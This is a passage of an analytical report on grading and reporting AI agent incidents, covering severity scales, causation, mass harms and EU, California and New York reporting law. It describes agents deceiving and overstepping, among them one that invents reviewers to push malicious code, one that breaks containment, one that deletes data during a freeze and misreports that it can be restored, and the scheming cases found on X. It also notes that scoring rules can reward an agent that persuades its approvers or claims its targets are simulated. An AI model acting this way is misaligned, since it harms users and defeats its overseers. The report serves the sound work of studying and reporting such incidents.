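### Scoring the refusal and an imagined approval

Suppose the maintainer had instead believed the invented reviewers and released the code, and it then ran on users' computers. The agent would have acted the same way up to the maintainer's decision. The unofficial ratings below apply each scheme's published definitions to both the actual incident and this hypothetical one.

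| Scheme | Code refused | Code approved and released |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | No score, since no flaw entered the software | 8.8 or 9.8 for the malicious release |
| GitLab, by actual effect | S4 or no incident | S1 if users lost data |
| GitLab, with its near-miss rule | S1 near miss | S1 |
| Microsoft's levels for agents | P1 | P0 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Harm not realised | Harm realised |
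| MIT harm levels | 1 in every category | Probably 2 or 3, depending on the number of victims and their losses |

Both CVSS scores assume that an outsider could take full control of a user's computer. The score is 9.8 if the attack needs nobody's help, and 8.8 if the rater decides that somebody had to take part, for instance by installing the update. The MIT rating could go higher than 3 for a popular project. Reuters compares this kind of attack to poisoning a city reservoir, and mentions NotPetya, which paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017.

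OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) rates the refused version very differently. The page, whose explanation is AI-generated, labels the event an incident rather than a hazard and lists economic and reputational harm. It argues that the event was "realized", but only the attempt took place. AISI looked for harm and found none, so treating this label as realised harm would mean counting damage that no investigation has established. The page also says that a British government lab developed the AI, but Anthropic did.

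### Should the score depend on the person's vigilance?

There is a good case for basing the score on the harm that actually occurred. Someone who has to pay compensation or add up last year's losses needs to know what happened to users. A refused submission takes up a few hours of people's time, while a compromised computer can do them far more harm, and giving both the same score would make loss statistics useless. Careful reviewers are also a safeguard, and AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage.

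The case against begins with the fact that the refusal had little to do with the agent. Demir had no connection to the project and was there because he hadn't found an internship. If one of those 20 firms had hired him, the same attempt might have ended differently. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Agents can also retry with little effort. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 2% of convincing malicious submissions. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. A team that had scored the first fifty refusals as trivial would have learned very little about this risk.

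Vigilance isn't a fixed safeguard here either, because the agent was working to weaken it. The agent invented reviewers to make people doubt a correct warning, and it nearly succeeded with Demir. His caution stopped the attempt, but that seems a poor reason to give it a lower score.

In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh kept the agent's code out, and his refusal made him the target of a public attack on his character. The incident would count as harmless on a scale that measured only whether the gatekeeper gave in, so any harm to the gatekeeper needs its own entry.

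Realised harm should depend on what the person did, since that is part of what happened. For potential harm, a rater should ask what would probably have followed if an ordinary reviewer, with the same time and information, had faced the same agent, so that the score doesn't depend on who happened to be watching. There is little evidence about how often ordinary reviewers are misled in this way, so a range would be more honest than a single level. GitLab's near-miss label is a workable shortcut.

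If every scam email is scored as the catastrophe it might have caused, the top level will fill up with spam. To prevent this, a team could reserve high near-miss ratings for attempts that reached someone with the power to approve them and that could plausibly have fooled that person. The UK incident clearly meets both conditions.

### Why CVSS discounts manipulation

CVSS's User Interaction metric lowers the score of an attack that needs someone other than the attacker to act. If EchoLeak had needed a click, the version 3.1 formula would have reduced Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2, and the US National Vulnerability Database's from 7.5 to 6.5. The labels would have dropped from "critical" to "high" and from "high" to "medium", even though the attacker could have stolen the same data.

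The discount is reasonable for an ordinary malicious link. Most people won't click, so the attack often fails, and a flaw that works without user action deserves attention first. But the metric counts the person as an obstacle to the attack, while a manipulative agent carries out its attack by persuading that person. Someone who writes a scam email usually sends it and hopes it works, whereas the agent in the UK incident answered objections in detail, produced a second opinion and approached the maintainers through another channel.

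Version 4.0 makes the mismatch slightly worse, because it treats attacks that need active help as less severe than those that need only passive help. A maintainer who reads the arguments, replies to two invented reviewers and then approves the code has given active help, so successful persuasion gets the metric's least severe value.

AIVSS inherits CVSS's lower score for attacks that need a person to take part, and its autonomy factor lowers the score again if a person must approve everything the agent does. An agent that is good at persuading people to approve its actions could get both reductions because of a safeguard it can defeat.

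Raters could fix this by choosing "none" for User Interaction whenever the agent can bring about the interaction. But the score would then not be comparable with other CVSS scores, which removes most of the reason for using CVSS. Describing the manipulation in the incident report would be simpler, including how many people the agent approached, whether it lied about who it was, and whether it carried on after someone objected.

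### Who caused the harm?

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the version where the maintainer approves the malicious code, users would have lost nothing if the agent had not submitted it, if the maintainer had not approved it, or if AISI had not allowed internet access. All three count as causes, but the test doesn't determine how much of the harm to attribute to each.

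The test can also miss causes. Suppose two maintainers can each release the code, and both approve it. Neither approval was necessary, because the other would have been enough, but the approvals clearly mattered.

In long conversations, it may be impossible to tell whether the harm would have happened without the agent. When Gomez and colleagues applied this but-for test to psychological harm, they found it unanswerable for individual interactions. For example, a man who already suspects his neighbours of spying on him might have confronted them anyway. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, the most common pattern was for users to seek out distorted beliefs and build on them, while the model mostly agreed rather than inventing things. A firm could compare similar groups of users before and after it changed the model, which might show how many extra people came to harm, but not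 which ones.

In many legal systems, another person's free, informed and deliberate choice can count as an intervening cause, which breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm that follows. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the rule doesn't transfer directly, but raters can still ask what the person knew when they made the choice.

| Case | What the person knew | Reasonable label for the agent's role |
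|---|---|---|
| A maintainer approves code after invented reviewers praise it (imagined) | The agent had hidden what mattered | Direct cause, through deception |
| A user approves a deletion that the agent called a "tidy-up" (imagined) | Not that files would disappear | Direct cause, through a misleading request |
| A user approves a deletion that the agent described accurately (imagined) | What was about to happen | Contributing factor |
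| A reporter publishes an AI paraphrase as a quotation (Ars Technica) | Could have checked the source | Contributing factor |
| A user acts on a false belief that a chatbot has endorsed for weeks | Hard to tell, since the conversations shaped the user's judgement | Contributing factor of uncertain size |

Many people would call the reporter's mistake overreliance, which seems fair because checking a quotation against its source is an ordinary part of the job. But the term describes the person's conduct and doesn't explain why the output was wrong. It should apply only if the person had a reason to check, and the time and means to do so. It also fits less well when many users make the same mistake. If one user in a thousand approves a dangerous command without reading it, the user may be the problem, but if half of them do, the problem is probably the approval screen.

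Even trained coders find these labels difficult. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. The share of agent-acted records with realised harm is 33%, but it could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

Their rules would also handle the imagined approval oddly. An event counts as the agent's action when no human choice intervenes before the consequential step. An approval is a human choice, so a coder could reasonably move the case to the group in which a person acted on output. That would remove the case from the registry's core set because the agent's plan had worked, even though the agent would have done exactly what it did in the real incident.

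Other people's decisions matter too. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that calling the agents rogue risks hiding the human decisions behind the incident. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, put more weight on the agents, which kept choosing unauthorised routes at several developers. These views are compatible, since poor supervision of a test and bad behaviour by the agent can both contribute to an incident.

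The severity score should reflect the full loss, even when several parties share the blame, and the causes should be listed next to it. Suppose an agent misleads a bank clerk into sending €240,000 of a customer's money to a fraudster, and an investigator blames the developer, the bank and the clerk equally. If each scored only its own share, each would record a loss of €80,000, even though the customer lost €240,000. Shares of blame may still be useful for settling who pays.

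### Small harms to many people

Influence over many conversations is also hard to score because each case may look minor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. That makes about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people in more than one group.

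These figures measure how many users show signs of distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed. In any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.02% of users, false alarms would account for 160,000 of the 560,000. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% figure to suicidal thoughts as well as psychosis and mania, but OpenAI estimated suicidal planning separately and got a figure twice as high.

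Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. They used a privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025, and separated the potential for harm from signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations | In 1.5 million | In 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,140 | 76,000 |
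| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 | 18,000 |
| Signs of severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | About 5,000 | Over 300,000 |

The last column matters because Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. They describe their rates of actual harm as probable lower bounds, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also make the rates too high.

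In validation, the classifier came within one level of a human's rating over 95% of the time, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", and most conversations aren't severe.

Rating incidents one at a time can hide a large total loss. Suppose each of the 48,000 daily conversations in which a user adopted a distorted view cost somebody $25, a figure invented for the example. On the MIT scale, any loss under $10,000 is a 1, so each incident would be negligible. Together they would cost $1.2 million a day, which is a 3, and $438 million a year, which is a 4, but the highest individual rating would still be 1.

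The total harm depends on the period measured, so a scorer has to choose the period in advance. The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A million people losing $25 each and one person losing $25 million are very different events with the same total. A report on this kind of harm should give the number of people affected, the typical loss and the worst known loss, all for a stated period.

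Psychological harm has no unit like the dollar. Gomez and colleagues found that distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't fit existing severity descriptions, and the incident they tested scored no higher than level 3 in any category. Counting cases at each level is probably the best available substitute, but someone has to look for the cases, because users won't report them all. In feedback that users chose to send, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

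### Adjusting for vulnerable victims

A $9,000 loss would count as negligible on the MIT scale, but it is nearly a third of a year's income for a family living on $30,000. A severity score for realised harm should reflect what the loss did to the actual victim, which fixed dollar bands can't do.

Raising the rating by one level for a vulnerable victim would be crude, since the family's $9,000 loss would then rank alongside losses of up to $1 million. Measuring the loss against the victim's income, or in weeks of disrupted life, would be more accurate. Adding a penalty for vulnerability as well would count the same thing twice.

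Vulnerability also affects how likely harm is. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm became more common as users' vulnerability increased, and were linked even more strongly to emotional attachment and to treating the model as an authority. Part of this correlation may arise because people in crisis are more likely to mention what went wrong. It is still a good reason to rate a fault's potential harm higher in an agent that advises people in debt than in one that recommends films.

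What the agent could tell about the person belongs in the assessment of its conduct. Pressing someone for a decision after they have said they can't cope is worse conduct than pressing a stranger who seems fine, even if both people lose the same amount.

Adjusting a score for a victim's vulnerability requires sensitive information. A firm would have to infer from private conversations who is ill, poor or isolated, and a rater without that information may rely on stereotypes, such as that every pensioner is easy to fool. It is safer to base the score on documented effects than on membership of a group. If a victim missed a rent payment or needed medical care after an incident, a rater can score that without deciding whether the person counts as vulnerable.

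## Can the agent's conduct be graded separately from the damage?

A score based on documented effects leaves out the agent's conduct, such as the Replit agent's disobedience. In 2026, three organisations published scales that grade conduct. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, grades it separately from damage. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, combines conduct with the strength of the evidence, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, combines it with how widespread the problem is.

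### METR's two axes

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and scores each case for overreach and deception. METR began the catalogue for a report on risks in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, for example by getting round a safeguard or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user.

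Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier, rating overreach by how hard the same thing would have been for a human to do, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

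The tiers depend on the oversight that would have been needed, not on who was actually watching, so the agent in the UK AISI incident would get the same rating whether or not a suspicious student had come across its code.

The ranking within each tier is less useful for ordinary incidents, because difficulty measures skill more than wrongdoing. Any employee could delete a database with a password they already have, so an agent that did this would rank low for overreach even if it had ignored a direct order. METR's choice makes more sense for its own purpose, which was to find out whether agents could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission.

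The definition also covers only conduct that goes against the user. If a user tells an agent to harass a colleague and it obeys, that doesn't count as overreach, however bad the conduct is. A company that adopted METR's axes would need a separate entry for harmful obedience.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no agent that effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if somebody had used it.

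| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, which document its models' behaviour and risks | 21 |
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

These counts don't measure how often agents misbehave. METR's evaluations produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it picked the 18 incidents it found most interesting. It was probably more likely to pick cases that combine overreach with deception. Anthropic's large share partly reflects how much it publishes, and METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Seven of the cases come from the system card for Opus 4.7, the model METR used as its grader, so a person should probably check those first.

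More broadly, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Reports of scheming on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for misconduct in ordinary use. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned without being covert, or covert without being misaligned. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop would therefore count as scheming-related.

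They found their incidents in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with either scheming or a strong reaction, and had an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9, and 895 got at least 5.
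4. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, had accounted for 112 posts.

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are posts that passed a filter designed to keep anything borderline. Only about one in 200 of them scored 5 or more.

The 0–9 score mostly measures how credible the evidence is. A 5 requires clear evidence, and scheming-related behaviour must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. A 7 requires strong evidence of behaviour that would concern a sceptical expert. The highest scores also require more serious or strategic behaviour.

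| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Because the score combines evidence with severity, a 5 might be a small lapse documented by an excellent transcript or a worse one documented by a partial screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the scores for choosing which cases to investigate, and they warn against treating them as an absolute measure of severity. Using the data to measure severity would require judging the evidence and the severity separately.

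The highest score, an 8, went to the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. Every other incident scored 7 or less, including one in which Claude Code deleted an entire production system containing two and a half years of students' work. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of conduct, because the matplotlib agent took several steps to pressure someone who had refused it, but it would be absurd as a measure of damage.

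The team had Claude rate harm separately, by how much work it took to put things right. The lower levels cover harm that needs no repair or only a routine fix. Higher levels cover harm that needs specialist help or outside intervention, and the top level is for global, irrecoverable harm. This scale could work well for agents, since it doesn't require a dollar value for a lost file. The rubric has seven levels but the answer format has only five, with no option for "very low" or "catastrophic", though this would be easy to fix.

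### What the 4.9-fold rise means

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents.

Wider use of agents might explain the rise in incidents. Several new agents and coding models came out during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework that appears in many of the reports. If people ran five times as many agents, incidents could have risen about fivefold without any agent behaving worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wider use from the effects of changes in the models or in what people report.

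The count also contains some duplicates. The team counted five posts about Replit as five separate incidents, but two appear to describe the same database deletion during a code freeze, and two others appear to describe the same later loss of a codebase. The fifth was a round-up of failures involving several companies' agents. The database deletion looks like the one from July 2025, before the study period began. A few such mistakes hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the monthly figures track when people posted rather than when agents misbehaved.

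People who post on X are more likely than typical AI users to work in technology, and many professionals can't publish transcripts from their jobs. A user also has to notice the behaviour and recognise that it matters, so the agents that hide their actions best are the least likely to appear. The Centre now runs an observatory that has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The observatory still relies on posts on X, mostly from software developers.

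### The loss-of-control levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Evidence of these signs determines a warning level. The report's summary describes a five-level scale but lists six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

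| Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or live use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across live uses, two or more signs in the same system or context, or signs that are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
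| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in live use, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system pursues its own goals with cascading effects |

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed that summer's incidents (the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the UK incident) at Level 2. It did so because the agents had affected real systems outside their test environments and the incidents all showed the same sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its commentary attributes 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions in the UK incident to Mythos 5, but AISI attributed 17 of 19 to it.

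Level 2 is defensible, but the published rules don't require it. The Institute for Security and Technology identified three signs in the UK incident: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Two signs in the same context are enough for Level 3 if a rater takes the "and/or" in the criteria literally. The Level 4 criteria include both three signs in one case and strategic concealment, and the UK agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The incident falls short of Level 4 only if the rater also requires widespread incidents and measurable harm. Another rater could argue for Level 1, because the incident began in a controlled evaluation.

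The levels also describe the overall state of AI risk, much like a national terrorism threat level. The same event would get a higher level if similar events became common elsewhere, which makes sense for a public warning but not for a severity score. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level in their February report.

Some of the signs are also very broad. The February report counts security flaws in AI-written code as evidence that models pursue the wrong goal, and cites an analysis that found flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files. People also write insecure code, and few would call an ordinary bug a loss of control.

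### Why grade conduct that did no harm?

The main argument for grading conduct is that the same behaviour can do far more damage next time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that harm depends both on what models tend to do and on what people entrust to them. The researchers compare records of minor misconduct to near-miss reports in aviation.

Developers have reason to grade an agent's conduct separately from the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an incident inside OpenAI in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It broke out of its isolated environment to submit them to a public code repository as well. The unwanted submission was a trivial harm, but a developer would want to know that a model would break containment for such a minor goal. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026)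 likewise calls the case it investigates a "serious incident" even though it caused no real-world harm.

The comparison with aviation is plausible, but it needs testing. Researchers could check whether models that overreach more often in evaluations go on to cause more damage per thousand hours of use. If they don't, conduct scores would still help engineers find faults but would be much less useful as warnings.

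### What did the agent know?

METR's definition of overreach requires judging what the agent did "knowingly". That seems manageable for the Replit deletion, which broke explicit instructions. It is harder in the UK incident, because Mythos 5 treated its targets as simulated for invalid reasons. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The intrusions by Anthropic's models raise the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the test instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, which gave the models a much better excuse than one an agent invents. Even so, Anthropic describes the behaviour it observed as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which suggests something between an honest mistake and deliberate wrongdoing.

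If graders accept what an agent appears to believe, an agent can lower its score by convincing itself that the people involved aren't real. Another agent that does the same thing but understands the situation would score higher. If developers then trained models to get lower scores, the models might learn to make better excuses without behaving any better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

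Graders can avoid most of this difficulty by recording facts they can check:

- whether the agent's instructions included the limit it crossed
- whether its written reasoning mentioned that limit
- whether it continued after someone objected
- whether it later gave a false account of what it had done

The second item needs some caution. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, so they trust cases more when the main evidence is what the agent did. A false account also doesn't prove deception. The Replit agent wrongly said that restoring the data wouldn't work, but it may have believed this.

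### Plain errors and false alarms

Scales that grade an agent's conduct can miss some of the worst damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a case in which Google's coding tool Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs and client work. In another case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A third agent, which controlled a cryptocurrency treasury, sent tokens worth about $270,000 to someone who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

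The researchers accept that poor understanding may explain such cases better than scheming does. They told the model that scored the posts to assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt, and to score possible mistakes below 5. Applied strictly, that rule should probably have excluded the Antigravity deletion, which the researchers describe as a misinterpretation, but it is among the 698 incidents. The total therefore seems to include some plain errors. Leaving them all out would be no better for measuring severity, because the harm to the owner of the photographs would then have no score.

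Grading conduct can also cause alarm when nobody has been hurt. Most of the harm from the "698 scheming incidents" was limited, minor or easy to undo, and 516 of the incidents had the lowest score that qualified, but the total sounds frightening. Cheating on one of METR's tests has no obvious victim. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that commentary on the summer's incidents was either very alarmist or far too dismissive. Publishing a conduct score without a harm score encourages alarm, and doing the reverse encourages people to be too dismissive.

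### Why the two ratings shouldn't be merged

The table gives an example of each combination of conduct and harm, with a reasonable response.

| | Little or no realised harm | Serious realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | An agent deletes the wrong draft, and the user restores it (imagined). Fix the fault during working hours. | Antigravity wipes a drive full of photographs and client work. Help the owner, and limit what the agent can delete. |
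| Knowing overreach or deception | The UK agent invents reviewers for malicious code, but the maintainer refuses it. Stop the agent, and check what it has done elsewhere. | An agent deletes a hospital's records after an order to stop, then hides what it did (imagined). Stop the agent, restore care and investigate. |

The hospital case is hypothetical because clear public examples of that combination are hard to find. Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not confirm that the most severe harms in their data came from strategic scheming.

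Suppose raters use a five-point scale for the conduct and harm columns of a report. They give the UK incident 4 for conduct and 1 for harm, and the Antigravity deletion 1 for conduct and 4 for harm. Both incidents then have a sum of 5, an average of 2.5 and a maximum of 4. Any method that treats the two ratings alike will produce a tie, even though the UK incident calls for an investigation of the agent and the Antigravity deletion calls for help with a ruined drive. Unequal weights would break the tie, but raters would have to decide how bad losing photographs is compared with inventing a reviewer.

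A merged score would also hide trends. If developers made agents more honest while companies gave them access to more valuable systems, conduct would improve but losses might grow. The merged score could stay flat, and a regulator who saw only that score would miss both changes.

A company can still use the higher of the two ratings to decide whether to wake an engineer, since either bad conduct or serious harm is reason enough. It should keep both in the record, because one can change without the other. When the Replit user recovered the data, the harm rating should have fallen, but the agent had still ignored the freeze.

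## Which incidents do laws and reporting proposals count as serious?

Reporting laws depend mainly on the harm an incident causes, so most regulators would care little that the Replit agent disobeyed instructions. A severity scale can have any number of levels, but a law needs a threshold above which a company must report. In the EU, California and New York, that threshold is so high that probably neither the Replit deletion nor EchoLeak would have crossed it.

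### What the EU's AI Act counts

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

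The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents but not near misses. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms the shared interests of people in several EU countries.

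The reporting deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity. They allow less time for a power failure than for a death, and a failure at one power station can spread while officials wait for a report.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a company that builds an agent on its own general-purpose model reports instead to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

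The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes criteria for what counts as "serious". Serious harm to health includes anything that puts a person in hospital, and psychological disease that stops someone from functioning day to day. Distress short of illness therefore doesn't seem to qualify. Damage to property must make it unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price, which is hard to apply to a database that was never bought. A breach of fundamental rights must interfere with them significantly and on a large scale.

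For critical infrastructure, the guidance counts a disruption as irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. A provider that doesn't yet know whether recovery is possible should file an initial report. If an agent wiped a hospital network's records and, like the Replit agent, wrongly said they couldn't be restored, the provider might have to report within two days and correct the report later.

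The guidance also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, through a person's decision. Its first example is a system that misreads a medical image, which leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But the guidance excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors" by users, so a provider could argue that a doctor who relied too heavily on the system made such an error. That argument gets weaker as over-reliance becomes more common and therefore easier to expect.

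### Has the duty started?

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Sources disagree about whether it also postponed incident reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73, which requires incident reporting, has applied since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

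The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) partly supports both. It gives those later dates to three sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the duty's start date formally hasn't changed. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amendment also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the later dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force but to apply to almost nobody, and Latvijas Banka's dates are the better practical guide.

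The exemption could apply to some agents for years. An agent for screening job applicants that goes on sale in November 2027 would remain outside the duty until its vendor significantly changes its design. Vendors often replace the model behind an agent, so the exemption could end sooner if a new model counts as a significant change of design.

### The code for general-purpose models

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it still have the legal duty to report.

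Under Commitment 9 of the code, a signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining kinds of harm. The period starts when the signatory learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The code explicitly counts mental as well as physical harm to health.

The category for cybersecurity breaches is probably the most useful one for agents. It covers cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model, or someone else, copies the model's weights out of secure storage. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. On its own, the category makes a break-in reportable even if nobody can show further damage. But under the code, the Act's definitions prevail, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity. A cautious company would report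 the break-in, though its lawyers could argue that it didn't have to.

Signatories update their report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The full report covers the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. The AI Office therefore receives data on near misses through this route only when a serious incident has also happened.

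### California and New York

California's SB 53 regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable models available. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
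- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

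Gomez and colleagues say that stolen weights also count if the theft leads to property damage. They cite section 1107, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds to the Labor Code. The bill puts the reporting duty in the Business and Professions Code, though, and the two parts may use different definitions.

Under this definition, a broken finger would be reportable if it resulted from a loss of control, but $900 million in losses across thousands of businesses would not be if nobody was hurt.

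The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. It covers only a model that deceives its own developer, and it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The agent in the UK AISI incident invented reviewers to fool an open-source project's maintainers, who weren't its developer, so that deception wouldn't qualify.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts California's definition but allows only 72 hours to report, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

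A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will take reports from developers and the public. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists what a report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California's list is similar. Neither includes a severity rating, so researchers comparing incidents would have to rate them from the short descriptions. They might not be able to get those descriptions in California, where the state's public records law doesn't cover the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

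Davis Polk adds that New York's office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the state rules have no federal counterpart for now.

| Rule | Harm required | Near misses covered | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | One of the Act's four kinds of harm | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office |
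| EU code, Commitment 9 | The Act's four kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Only as supporting data in later reports | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
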